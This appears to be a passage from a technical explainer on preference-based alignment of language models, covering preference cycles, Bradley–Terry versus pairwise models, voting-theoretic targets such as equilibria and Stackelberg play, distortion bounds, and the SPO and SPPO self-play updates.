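Huang and colleagues use the separation in a training method called Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization (DSPPO). It modifies SPPO, a self-play algorithm that the section on a single training round explains. Standard SPPO keeps the preference model fixed, while DSPPO changes the mixture of its two parts. In round t the score is

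s_t = (1 + λ/√t) × transitive part + (1 − λ/√t) × cyclic part,

where λ controls how strongly training favours the ranking at the start. They prove that the duality gap of the average policy, the equal mixture of the policies from all T rounds, shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, the rate that SPPO achieves with a fixed preference model.

They tested the method on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's responses with those of GPT-4-Turbo. After three rounds with the preference models built on Gemma-2B, the win rate, adjusted for the judge's bias towards long answers, was 40.1% for SPPO with Bradley–Terry, 43.0% for SPPO with the hybrid model and 44.8% for DSPPO with the hybrid model. With the preference models built on Llama, the corresponding win rates were 40.6%, 40.6% and 41.9%. Setting λ to −2, which emphasises the cyclic part first, lowered DSPPO's win rate to 37.3%.

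These gains probably don't come from handling cycles better. With the recommended λ = 1, the first round gives the cyclic part no weight and doubles the transitive part. By the third and last round, the transitive part has a weight of 1.58 and the cyclic part 0.42. In the running example, these weights make A the Condorcet winner in all three rounds, and the cycle would not return until round 22. For a cycle of this strength, DSPPO would have trained the policy towards "always A" throughout the experiment.

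### How training data affect a reward model

The best Bradley–Terry scores change with the mixture of responses in the training data, but a pairwise model's targets do not, as the first section explained. This difference matters most in self-play, where the policy generates new responses in every round. Suppose a developer trains a new Bradley–Terry model on pairs sampled from the running example's equilibrium policy, which gives A, B and C with probabilities 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7. Every response wins exactly half the time against this mixture, so the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. With enough data, a pairwise model trained on the same comparisons would still recover the win probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6.

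Munos and colleagues conclude that developers have to retrain a reward model from scratch as the policy changes, but can keep a preference model and update it with new data. The new data matter because a policy may learn to exploit the model's errors on responses that the old data barely covered.

Their experiments do not show which kind of model is better. They trained summarisation policies with both, but caution that a fair comparison would have to account for the quality of the two learned models.

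### A test for cycles

A preference model can be tested for cycles by checking only groups of three responses. Liu and colleagues prove that if there are no ties, any longer cycle includes three responses that form a cycle themselves. Suppose y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃, and the cycle continues through further responses back to y₁. If y₃ beats y₁, the first three already form a cycle. If y₁ beats y₃, we can leave out y₂ and get a shorter cycle. Repeating this eventually produces a cycle of three. They also prove that the responses can be scored in a way that matches every majority preference if and only if there is no cycle.

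The count itself requires little work. If response i beats w_i of the other n − 1 responses, then

number of cyclic triples = n(n−1)(n−2)/6 − Σ_i w_i(w_i − 1)/2.

The first term counts all triples. The second term counts the triples without a cycle, since in each of these exactly one response beats the other two. In the running example each response beats one other, so the formula gives 1 − 0 = 1.

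This count means little without a baseline. Two of the eight possible outcomes for a triple are cycles, so a judge who tossed a coin for every comparison would make 25% of triples cyclic on average. Real responses differ in quality, which makes accidental cycles rarer. A better baseline is to fit a Bradley–Terry model to the data, use it to simulate verdicts for the same pairs, and count the cycles. Repeating the simulation many times shows how many cycles noise alone would produce if every response had a single score.

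Real cycles are much easier to distinguish from noise with more verdicts per pair. With one verdict per pair, the true preferences of the running example produce an apparent cycle 39% of the time, but the best Bradley–Terry fit, which has no cycles, also produces one 23% of the time. With 101 independent verdicts per pair, the figures are about 98% and 0.1%. Most preference datasets have only a few labels per pair, so they can reveal cycles in aggregate but rarely on a particular prompt. Asking an automated judge the same question repeatedly does not solve this, because the judge may make the same mistake each time.

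A cyclic triple also counts the same whether its preferences are strong or almost tied, so the smallest margin in each cycle, measured from one half, is worth recording. In a three-way cycle, the best single response has a duality gap of twice this margin, so ignoring a cycle with a smallest margin of 0.005 would leave a gap of only 0.01.

The other half of the test compares how well the Bradley–Terry and pairwise models predict held-out comparisons. Both should use the same base model and training data. On the running example, the correct preference function predicts 73% of individual verdicts and the Bradley–Terry fit predicts 53%. If one comparison in twenty came from a cycle like this and the two models did equally well on the rest, the overall difference would be one percentage point. A small benchmark gain could therefore mean that strong cycles exist but are rare, or that there are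 none.

A preference model can predict better than Bradley–Terry even when there are no cycles. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time, the ranking is clearly A, B, C. Bradley–Terry still does not fit, because the first two preferences would require A to beat C 69% of the time. Evidence for cycles requires both more cyclic triples than the Bradley–Terry baseline and better predictions on those triples.

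### Cycles in human choices

Psychologists and economists found circular choices in people long before language models existed. In 1954 Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Seventeen made circular choices, and the group's majority preferences also formed a cycle.

In 1969, Amos Tversky studied choices among a series of gambles, each with a slightly better chance of winning than the last but a slightly smaller prize. Some participants overlooked the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and took the larger prize, but chose the better odds when comparing the two ends of the series, so their preferences formed a cycle. Tversky had selected participants who showed this tendency in a preliminary session, so his results show that such cycles can occur, but not how common they are.

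A language model's responses also differ in several ways at once, such as accuracy, length and tone, so similar choices are plausible. But these experiments used options designed to create a conflict, and ordinary pairs of responses may rarely create one.

### Cycles in automated judges

Xu and colleagues measured cycles using AlpacaEval's instructions and the responses of 20 language models. They took three models at a time and counted the instructions on which the judge's preferences among the three responses were circular. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. The table shows their results for coherence, one of four criteria:

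| Judge | Material | Cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Answers to instructions | 4.0–8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Answers to instructions | 20.9–22.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Summaries | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Summaries | 1.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Summaries | 2.2% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | Summaries | 4.1% |
| Coin tosses | Any | 25% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles at close to the rate expected from random choices. GPT-4-Turbo produced far fewer, and its rate was highest when the three models being compared were about equally good. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* also reports fewer cycles for GPT-4o than for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. All of these judges are older than the leading models of 2026, which may produce even fewer cycles.

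Gupta and Kumar stress the less reassuring result that between 33% and 67% of documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and criterion. Much of this is because each document's eight summaries form 56 triples, any of which could be cyclic. Even Llama's rate of 0.8% per triple amounts to an average of 0.45 cycles per document. If cycles occurred independently, about 36% of documents would have at least one, and the observed figure was 33%.

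Mistral's cycles were more concentrated. If cycles had occurred independently at its rate, about 90% of documents would have had at least one, but only half did. One document had 17 of the 20 cycles possible among eight summaries. Gupta and Kumar say in one place that the cycles are sparse noise and in another that they are not random noise. The clustering doesn't show which description is right, because a single mistaken verdict among eight summaries can create up to six cycles.

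Xu and colleagues provide better evidence that position bias does not cause all cycles. They still found cycles, though far fewer, among instructions where GPT-4-Turbo gave the same verdicts in both orders. Adding a checklist of criteria to the prompt slightly reduced the number of cycles, while asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased cycles.

Cycles mostly disappear when results are averaged over many prompts. When Xu and colleagues scored each pair of responses in both orders, they found no cycle among the overall win rates of the 20 models. This does not rule out cycles in the game, because an equilibrium policy has to win at least half the time against any opponent on each prompt separately. Averages can also produce cycles too small to be meaningful. In Munos and colleagues' results, an RLHF policy beats a self-play policy 51.1% of the time, the self-play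 policy beats one of their Nash-MD policies 50.1% of the time, and that policy beats the RLHF policy 50.1% of the time.

### How likely cycles are in theory

Liu and colleagues calculated how often a group's preferences would form a cycle when each person's preferences are consistent. Three responses can be ranked in six ways. The researchers drew the share of the population holding each ranking at random, and about 6% of the draws led to a cycle.

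Their theorem covers n responses and m annotators, with at least three of each. If each annotator independently picks one of the possible rankings with equal probability, then

P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The probability approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The same form holds under the Luce model, the scheme of weighted draws behind the previous section's result on Condorcet winners. In that case the constants also depend on the number of annotators and on the limits within which the weights must lie.

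The result is less surprising than it sounds, because it requires only one cycle among all the responses. If three annotators rank responses at random, one triple in 18 forms a cycle on average. Sixty-four responses contain 41,664 triples, so the expected number of cycles is over 2,300.

The assumptions also fit real annotation poorly. They require each annotator to have a strict ranking of all n responses, but annotators usually see only a few pairs, and different people label different pairs. The limits on the weights may not suit prompts with one clearly correct answer.

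A more serious limitation is that the theorem's cycles arise by chance in a small panel, except where responses have equal weights. In the Luce model, a randomly drawn annotator prefers response i to response j with probability λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j), where λ_i and λ_j are the weights. This is exactly a Bradley–Terry model with scores log λ. If the weights differ, the preferences of the whole population cannot contain a cycle, and the majorities of a large enough panel will favour the response with the higher weight in each pair. For a preference function defined over the whole population, the theorem's cycles are therefore sampling noise.

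Disagreement between groups with different priorities can keep a population's preferences cyclic, however many people the developer asks. This would happen in a large population divided equally between people like Ana, Bob and Carla. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that all annotators share the same weights. The developer has to measure whether groups of real annotators differ in this way.

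### The case for a single score

A sceptic could accept these measurements and still prefer a reward model, because most triples are not cyclic, stronger judges produce fewer cycles, and many of the remaining cycles involve responses of similar quality, where judges are most likely to make mistakes. *ELSPR* (2025), a method for cleaning the data used to train judges, treats cycles as inconsistencies to remove.

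Gupta and Kumar's results support part of this view. They removed the cycles from each judge's rankings by reversing as few verdicts as possible, but the repaired rankings did not consistently agree better with human ratings. For all four judges, Bradley–Terry scores agreed with the human ratings exactly as well as simple win rates. On RewardBench 2, Bradley–Terry was level with the General Preference Model when both used the larger base model.

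However, these tests are not well suited to finding a benefit. Human ratings on a five-point scale form a ranking by design, and most RewardBench 2 questions have one correct response, so a model can't score better on either test by representing a genuine cycle. A fairer test would compare the two kinds of model on triples that many people have judged independently, especially for prompts on which groups of people disagree.

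The choice also depends on how the developer plans to use the model. For ranking a fixed set of responses to questions with clear answers, a reward model takes less compute and is probably as good. In self-play the mixture of responses keeps changing, but a pairwise model's targets don't change with it, which is an advantage even when the preferences contain no cycles.

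## Choosing the equilibrium or another target

A developer could use the same preference model's estimates of P(y≻y') to train for the equilibrium policy, the response with the highest average win rate, or the best reply to one particular rival. In the running example, these targets lead to different models.

### Majority winners and other voting axioms

Supporters of the equilibrium argue from majority rule that if one response beats every other more than half the time, the model should give that response. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, call a method Condorcet consistent if its only solution is the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. Smith consistency extends the idea to prompts without a winner. A Smith-consistent method gives only responses from the Smith set described earlier, whose members all beat every response outside it.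 If there are no ties, the equilibrium policy has both properties. Reward maximisation can fail both when preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model.

Requiring Condorcet consistency is a value judgement that critics of majority rule dispute. In the earlier example with five labellers, response 3 is the Condorcet winner, but two of the five rank it last. Reward maximisation picks response 1, which every labeller ranks first or second. Halpern and colleagues describe picking response 1 as favouring broad acceptability over a narrower majority, and note the classic complaint that this rewards bland answers over distinctive ones.

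Two more properties follow from the equilibrium's definition. An equilibrium policy remains an equilibrium when a response it never gives is removed, because it still wins at least half the time against every remaining response. If the same policy is an equilibrium for two groups of annotators, it is also an equilibrium for the combined population, because its win rate there is a weighted average of its win rates in the two groups.

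The equilibrium also handles near-copies, which language models often produce, better than reward maximisation does. Suppose the comparison pool contains one text for A, one for B and three wordings of C, and annotators compare every pair of texts equally often. B then wins 55% of its comparisons and A only 52.5%, so reward maximisation picks B, which loses to A 90% of the time. The equilibrium policy gives A, B and C the same total shares as it would without the duplicates.

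The equilibrium policy violates regularity, the plausible axiom that adding an option should never make an existing option more likely. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) proves this for maximal lotteries. If only A and B were available, the equilibrium policy would always give A. Adding C raises B's probability from 0 to 1/7, although preferences between A and B are unchanged. B enters the mixture because it beats C.

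### Mixing responses for a divided population

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium also reflects a divided population better than reward maximisation does. In their earlier example of three groups of similar size, the first group prefers response 2 to response 1, the second prefers 1 to 3 and the third prefers 3 to 2. The equilibrium policy mixes the three responses almost evenly. As the groups' sizes change, this policy changes smoothly, while reward maximisation jumps from one response to another. Munos and colleagues consider the near-even mixture fairer, since each group favours one of the three responses.

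The equilibrium policy does change smoothly with the groups' shares, but a response's probability does not track how many people prefer it. The probabilities of responses 1, 2 and 3 equal the shares of the third, second and first groups, respectively. When the first group shrinks, response 3 becomes rarer, even though that group has no opinion about response 3. If the shares are 2%, 49% and 49%, the policy gives response 2 49% of the time, although only 2% of people prefer response 2 to anything and 49% prefer response 3 to it.

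The same mismatch can occur when each person has a complete ranking. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2026) solves the game for three groups who rank the responses A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. If the groups make up 40%, 35% and 25% of the population, the paper's formula gives an equilibrium of 50% A, 20% B and 30% C. The equilibrium policy therefore gives C more often than B, although more people rank B first.

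### When 51% is enough

If one response beats every rival 51% to 49%, it is the Condorcet winner, so the equilibrium policy always gives it, and users who prefer another response never get that one. When there are no ties, a Condorcet winner exists whenever the preferences contain no cycle. One can also exist when the other responses form a cycle, as Z did in the earlier four-response example.

Liu and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from their result that Condorcet winners are rare. They worry that a policy that gives a single response suppresses minority views, particularly when a prompt asks for an opinion, and present the equilibrium as a way to preserve those views without an added penalty. But their result concerns small panels. As the previous section explained, a large population that follows the same model has preferences of the Bradley–Terry form. The response with the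 highest weight is then the Condorcet winner, so the equilibrium policy always gives that response.

A KL penalty makes the equilibrium less one-sided. If one of two responses is preferred 51% of the time and the reference policy gives each equally often, the regularised equilibrium gives the preferred response 52.5% of the time at a penalty weight of τ = 0.1, 73% at τ = 0.01 and almost always at τ = 0.001. How often the policy gives the less preferred response therefore depends on τ, which developers usually set for other reasons.

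A stricter standard is preference matching, which Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2024. If preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model with scores r(y), the target is

π(y) proportional to exp(r(y)).

With two responses and a 51% preference, this policy gives the favourite 51% of the time. With nine equally good rivals instead of one, it gives the favourite about 10% of the time. The RLHF solution from the first section matches preferences if τ = 1 and the reference policy is uniform. Real reference policies are far from uniform, so Xiao and colleagues modified the RLHF objective to reach the same target. Nobody has settled what the target should be when preferences do not fit Bradley–Terry, as in the running example.

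### What a different payoff can change

A developer could try to fix this by changing the game's payoff from P(y≻y') to Ψ(P(y≻y')), where Ψ turns a probability into a score. With Ψ(t) = t, this is the ordinary preference game. With Ψ(t) = log(t/(1 − t)), the score is the log-odds, and the game reduces to reward maximisation if the Bradley–Terry model holds.

Shi and colleagues work out which functions preserve the voting properties, assuming no ties:

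- The game is Condorcet consistent exactly when Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) for every t ≥ ½ and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for every t < ½.
- If Ψ is continuous at ½, the game is Smith consistent exactly when, in addition, Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½) for every t.

The first condition requires only that majority wins and losses fall on the correct side of Ψ(½). The second also makes the game symmetric between the two players. Shi and colleagues treat the errors of a learned preference model as another transformation of the true preferences. A model that gets every majority right therefore keeps Condorcet consistency, however badly it estimates the margins. Smith consistency also requires the model's two estimates for each pair to sum to one, which several preference models in use do not guarantee.

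These properties leave the proportions inside the Smith set open. In the running example, three Smith-consistent payoffs give three different policies, and only the original payoff keeps the 50% guarantee:

| Payoff | A | B | C | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference probability | 29% | 14% | 57% | 50% |
| Log-odds | 25% | 12% | 64% | 47% |
| +1 for a majority win, −1 for a loss | 33% | 33% | 33% | 40% |

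None of these payoffs matches preferences. Under Bradley–Terry, the response with the highest score is the Condorcet winner, so every Condorcet-consistent payoff makes the model always give that response.

Shi and colleagues prove that giving up Condorcet consistency does not help either. Let q_i be the target probability of response i. They consider payoffs f(q_i/q_j) for response i against a different response j, with f smooth, and a constant payoff C for a response against itself. The ratio q_i/q_j is what a comparison reveals under Bradley–Terry. The same f and C must work for any target and any number of responses n, and the target must be the only equilibrium. The obstacle appears in four steps:

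1. If the target is the only equilibrium, it must earn the same payoff against every response the opponent could give.
2. This must stay true when a little target probability moves from one response to another. Only functions of the form f(u) = a log u + b + c/u allow that.
3. With such a function, the payoff against response j equals −a log q_j + (C − b + c(n − 1))q_j, plus terms that are the same for every j. For this to be equal across all j and all targets, a must be 0 and C must equal b − c(n − 1).
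4. Since C may not depend on n, c must be 0. Every payoff then equals b, and every policy is an equilibrium, so the target is not unique.

The proof also gives the exception that Shi and colleagues note. If C may depend on n, then b = 0, c = −1 and C = n − 1 satisfy the conditions. For a language model, n is the number of texts it could write, so the exception has little practical use.

### Average win rates and fixed opponents

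IPO, the fixed-opponent method from the first section, maximises

P(π≻μ) − τ KL(π‖π_ref),

where μ is a fixed distribution of responses. The solution gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y) exp(P(y≻μ)/τ). Without the penalty, the policy always gives the response that does best against μ. If μ is the comparison pool, that is the response with the highest average win rate.

Every response in the running example is the right answer to some opponent. The table compares the unpenalised targets, including the leader's policy from the next subsection:

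| Target | Policy | Lowest win rate | Win rate against an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 2/7 A, 1/7 B, 4/7 C | 50% | 50% |
| Highest average win rate, even pool | Always A | 40% | 60% |
| Best reply to "always A" | Always C | 30% | 47% |
| Best reply to "always C" | Always B | 10% | 43% |
| Leader in the sequential game | Always A | 40% | 60% |

With a penalty, IPO produces a less extreme policy than reward maximisation. For a uniform reference policy and opponent and τ = 0.1, it gives A 69% of the time, B 13% and C 18%, whereas the RLHF solution gives A 99.5% of the time. The less extreme policy also raises the lowest win rate from about 40% to 46%. Azar and colleagues, who proposed IPO, argued that reward-based methods overfit because a Bradley–Terry score difference grows without limit as a preference approaches certainty, while a win rate can never exceed one.

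### A leader and a follower

Pásztor and colleagues replace the simultaneous game with a sequential one, named after the economist Stackelberg. A Leader policy π gives a response y. A Follower policy ω sees y and replies with y'. Without penalties, the two solve

max over π of min over ω of the average of P(y≻y'), with y drawn from π and y' from ω given y.

Since the Follower sees the actual response, the Leader gains nothing by randomising. Its best choice is the response with the highest worst-case win rate, which is A in the running example. The Follower answers A with C, C with B and B with A. The Leader therefore always gives the same response, and the Follower provides variety if the user asks again.

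Pásztor and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a user who wants one particular response out of three in an evenly balanced cycle. Two independent draws from the equilibrium policy include that response 56% of the time, and three draws include it 70% of the time. Using the Leader followed by the Follower raises this to 67% for two responses and 100% for three. Much of this gain comes from not repeating an answer, because drawing from the equilibrium policy without repeats would also give 67% and 100%.

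In their first experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, to play both roles. As the Follower, the model saw its earlier answer and an instruction to improve it. A preference model fitted to HelpSteer2, a set of 11,826 human-annotated dialogues, supplied the comparisons. The baselines were RLOO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and Nash-MD-PG, which approximates the regularised equilibrium. The table shows how often the preference model chose each policy's response over the opponent's:

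| Opponent | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained starting model | 73.4% | 80.0% |
| RLOO | 61.3% | 65.6% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 50.3% | 59.4% |
| Leader | – | 60.5% |

The Leader ties with Nash-MD-PG, so the sequential game did not produce better first answers. The Follower's lead requires generating a second answer, but the extra attempt alone does not explain it, since the preference model favoured Nash-MD-PG's revisions of its own answers only 49.3% of the time. The same preference model was used for both training and evaluation, so these results don't show whether people would prefer the revisions.

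A second experiment trained Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that had so far learned only from example answers. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 8.8% to 35.0% as the Leader and 44.6% as the Follower, compared with 33.4% for a version of the same model trained with DPO. Without the length adjustment, DPO ranks first with 40.2%, followed by the Follower with 34.5% and the Leader with 25.6%. On IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions, the Follower's score rose only from 59.9% to 61.9% with training. The model had scored 67.5% when answering prompts directly before training, and the DPO version scored 75.2%. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the target from that of the data, because the DPO model had learned from responses and feedback by stronger models and no equilibrium method was included.

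### How much average utility each target can lose

A comparison records which response someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Distortion measures the loss in average utility that can result. It is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over populations. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate it in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assuming unlimited comparisons and users who may differ in how they value each response, on a scale from 0 to 1. A user with utilities u prefers y to y' with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(y'))), so a higher β means more consistent choices.

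For the equilibrium policy, the proof takes three lines. Let U be its average utility and U' that of the best policy. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against the best policy, and its win rate can exceed one half by at most β(U/4 − ℓU'), where ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β. Therefore U/4 ≥ ℓU', and

U'/U ≤ 1/(4ℓ) = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a lower figure for every number of responses. The proof uses a population in which a small minority values one response at 1 and the rest at 0, while the majority values that response at 0 and every other response at a tiny positive amount. The group sizes make every win rate exactly one half, so the comparisons don't show which response has by far the highest average utility.

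Gölz and colleagues bound the loss from choosing the highest average win rate by the square of the equilibrium's figure. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, improve this to twice the equilibrium's figure, which is the smaller bound once β exceeds about 3.8. Using the smaller of the two gives:

| β | Chance of preferring a response worth 1 to one worth 0 | Bound for the equilibrium | Bound for the highest average win rate |
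|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 10.0 |

The gap is real for large β. Gölz and colleagues construct populations in which choosing the response with the highest average win rate loses a factor of nearly β. Alipour and Goyal prove the same upper bound for the Copeland rule, which picks the response with the most majority wins. The Copeland result matters in practice because many developers reduce several labels to a majority vote before fitting a reward model, which Halpern and colleagues note produces Copeland's ranking.

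A limit on KL divergence widens the difference. Gölz and colleagues describe three responses, a, b and c. Nearly all the comparisons involve c, but the reference policy almost never produces it, so the KL limit leaves a choice between a and b. Most users value a slightly, and a tiny minority values b highly. The reward model fits the frequent comparisons with c at the expense of the rare ones between a and b, and ranks b above a. The loss grows exponentially with β, while the equilibrium policy keeps its bound of about β/2 under any KL limit. The example depends on a mismatch between the comparison pool and the reference policy. It is not known whether RLHF can do as badly when the two coincide.

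A separate line of research models dissatisfaction as the distance between a voter and a candidate. In this model, Charikar and colleagues proved in 2024 that maximal lotteries lead to at most three times the lowest possible average distance. According to *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026), every earlier rule with a better guarantee mixes exact or approximate maximal lotteries with another rule.

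Reproducing preference shares can also lead to high distortion. The random dictator rule draws one person and gives that person's favourite response. When everyone has the same utilities, this is exactly preference matching with r = βu. Alipour and Goyal show that the rule's distortion grows in proportion to the number of responses. With β = 5, one response of utility 1 and 999 of utility 0, the rule gives the good response only 13% of the time, while every Condorcet-consistent method would always give it.

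### Which target suits which use

When one response to a prompt beats all others by a wide margin, most of these targets lead to the same answer, and a developer can choose the method that needs the least compute. The choice of target matters when people disagree or when the comparison pool is unbalanced.

The equilibrium policy suits a developer who doesn't know which rivals the model will face, or whose pool contains many near-copies or rarely includes the responses the model will give. The developer must also accept randomly varying answers and deploy the model at a temperature that preserves the policy's proportions. If every user should get the same answer, the Leader's policy has the best worst case. Adding the Follower makes sense when users can ask for another attempt, as in drafting or summarising, and there is enough compute to generate a second response.

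Maximising the average win rate is a reasonable target when the aim is an answer that few people object to and the pool fairly represents the alternatives. Training against a fixed opponent suits a narrower goal, such as beating the model currently in use, provided the developer also checks the result against other opponents. When a contested question has a few distinct answers and the aim is to show users the spread of opinion, preference matching suits that aim better than any equilibrium, and a modified reward objective is the way to train for it.

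## One round of self-play training, step by step

Most methods that train towards the equilibrium policy repeat one update, which raises the probability of responses that tend to beat the current policy π_t.

### The multiplicative-weights update

Write P(y≻π_t) for the win rate of response y against π_t, which is the average of P(y≻y') over responses y' drawn from π_t. The next policy should favour responses with high win rates, but those win rates hold only while the opponent is π_t, so a single round should not change the policy too much. One way to balance the two is to choose the policy π that maximises

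(average of P(y≻π_t) for y drawn from π) − (1/η) KL(π‖π_t).

This is the RLHF objective from the first section with the win rate as the reward, π_t as the reference policy and 1/η as the strength of the penalty. Its solution has the same form as before:

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) exp(η P(y≻π_t)) / Z_t, where Z_t = Σ_y π_t(y) exp(η P(y≻π_t)).

The new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(η × its win rate). The normaliser Z_t makes the probabilities add up to one. This rule is called multiplicative weights or Hedge, and Freund and Schapire analysed it in the 1990s.

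In the running example, one round with η = 1 from equal probabilities gives:

| Response | Old probability | Win rate | exp(win rate) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.600 | 1.822 | 0.367 |
| B | 0.333 | 0.433 | 1.542 | 0.311 |
| C | 0.333 | 0.467 | 1.595 | 0.322 |

Z_1 is the average of the fourth column, 1.653. A second round moves the probabilities to 0.402, 0.286 and 0.313.

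C becomes less likely in both rounds, although the equilibrium policy produces it 4/7 of the time. If a and b are the current probabilities of A and B, C's win rate is 0.5 + 0.1a − 0.2b, which exceeds one half only when A is more than twice as likely as B. Because the update depends on the current policy, it can move a response's probability away from its equilibrium value for many rounds.

### Why the average policy approaches equilibrium

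Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, connected this kind of self-play to online learning, the study of algorithms that choose repeatedly against changing opponents. Their framework, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), works with any "no-regret" algorithm. Regret measures how many more wins the best single policy would have had against the same opponents:

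Reg(T) = max over π of Σ_t P(π≻π_t) − Σ_t P(π_t≻π_t).

An algorithm has no regret if Reg(T)/T goes to zero as the number of rounds T grows, whatever the opponents do. In self-play, each P(π_t≻π_t) term in the regret equals one half. The average of P(π≻π_t) over the rounds is π's win rate against the average policy, the equal mixture of all iterates. Reg(T)/T is therefore the best opponent's win rate against the average policy, minus one half. The duality gap is twice that, or 2Reg(T)/T, so when any no-regret algorithm plays against itself, its average policy approaches equilibrium.

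Swamy and colleagues start their proof with two copies of the algorithm that play each other, then use the game's symmetry to show that one copy is enough.

For multiplicative weights, three steps show how fast the regret shrinks:

1. Take the logarithm of the update and add it up over T rounds. For any response y, η Σ_t P(y≻π_t) − Σ_t log Z_t = log(π_{T+1}(y)/π_1(y)). A probability cannot exceed one, so the right-hand side is at most log(1/π_1(y)).
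2. Z_t is the average of exp(η × win rate) over responses from π_t. These win rates lie between 0 and 1 and average one half. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, then gives log Z_t ≤ η/2 + η²/8.
3. Substitute this limit and divide by ηT. The win rate of y against the average policy exceeds one half by at most L/(ηT) + η/8, where L is the largest value of log(1/π_1(y)).

The best choice is η = √(8L/T), which guarantees a duality gap of at most √(2L/T). In the running example L is log 3, so 220 rounds with η at about 0.2 guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, down from 0.2 for the uniform starting policy. Halving this bound again would take four times as many rounds. Swamy and colleagues also prove a faster rate, proportional to 1/T up to logarithmic factors, when one option beats all the others by a clear margin.

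The SPO experiments used simulated control tasks, not language models. Each trajectory, the record of one attempt at a task, received a reward equal to its win rate against a queue of 10 to 100 recent trajectories, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm maximised that reward. In a test with three options and three groups whose combined preferences formed a cycle, SPO came very close to the exact equilibrium for a range of group sizes. Training with a continually updated reward model typically led to a single option.

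In another test, a simulated four-legged robot had to choose a direction, and each direction lost to those slightly ahead of it. During training, the robot's final position moved round in full circles, so each policy favoured some directions, but together they covered all of them on average.

When Swamy and colleagues flipped some of the preference labels at random, SPO matched the reward model in some environments and did noticeably worse in others, probably because it had no learned model to average out the errors. The queue also doesn't carry over to language models. Responses to different prompts can't be compared, so each prompt needs several responses of its own.

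### SPPO's version for language models

A language model has too many possible responses for anyone to compute Z_t or set each probability by hand. It can, however, report the log-probability of a given response, by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, therefore take the logarithm of the update:

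log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) = η P(y≻π_t) − log Z_t.

The left-hand side is the log-ratio of the response, written ℓ(y) below. It is positive if the response becomes more likely and negative if it becomes less likely. Their algorithm, SPPO, treats the right-hand side as a target and fits the log-ratios to it by squared error. One round has five steps:

1. Sample K = 5 responses to each prompt from π_t at temperature 1.
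2. Score every pair with PairRM, the small preference model described earlier.
3. Estimate each response's win rate P̂(y) as its average probability of beating the five samples. The comparison with itself counts as one half.
4. Keep the responses with the highest and lowest average PairRM scores.
5. Train the model to minimise the average of [ℓ(y) − η(P̂(y) − ½)]² over the responses kept.

The loss in step 5 replaces log Z_t with η/2, so a response's target is zero if it wins half its comparisons, positive if it wins more, and negative if it wins less. In the first round of the running example, with η = 1, the targets are 0.100 for A, −0.067 for B and −0.033 for C. The exact log-ratios are 0.097, −0.069 and −0.036, so the replacement makes almost no difference.

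Counting a response's comparison with itself moves its estimated win rate towards one half. With five samples, a response that always beats the other four gets 0.9, and one that always loses to them gets 0.1. On average, the distance from one half shrinks by a fifth, which has the same effect as reducing η by a fifth.

### How good the constant is

Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, gives a general formula for normalisers of this kind. Applied to the preference game, where the average win rate against oneself is one half, it becomes

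log Z_t = η/2 + KL(π_t‖π_{t+1}).

The constant η/2 is therefore too small unless the update leaves the policy unchanged. The error is negligible for small steps. In the first round of the example, it is 0.003 with η = 1. With η = 1000, the value Wu and colleagues used, log Z_1 would be 598.9, while η/2 is 500.

Wu and colleagues justify the constant by comparing two extremes. If a fair coin toss decides every preference and there are very many responses, each response wins about half its comparisons and log Z_t approaches η/2. If the responses have a strict ranking and the better one always wins, win rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and log Z_t approaches log((e^η − 1)/η), which is 0.54 for η = 1 and about 993 for η = 1000. They chose η/2 because irrational and circular preferences partly motivated their work, but they suggest that the constant could be tuned instead.

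In the coin-toss case, there is nothing to learn because all responses have the same win rate against the policy. In the ranked case with η = 1000, the exact update raises the probability only of responses with win rates above 99.3%, while SPPO's loss has a positive target for every response with a win rate above 50%.

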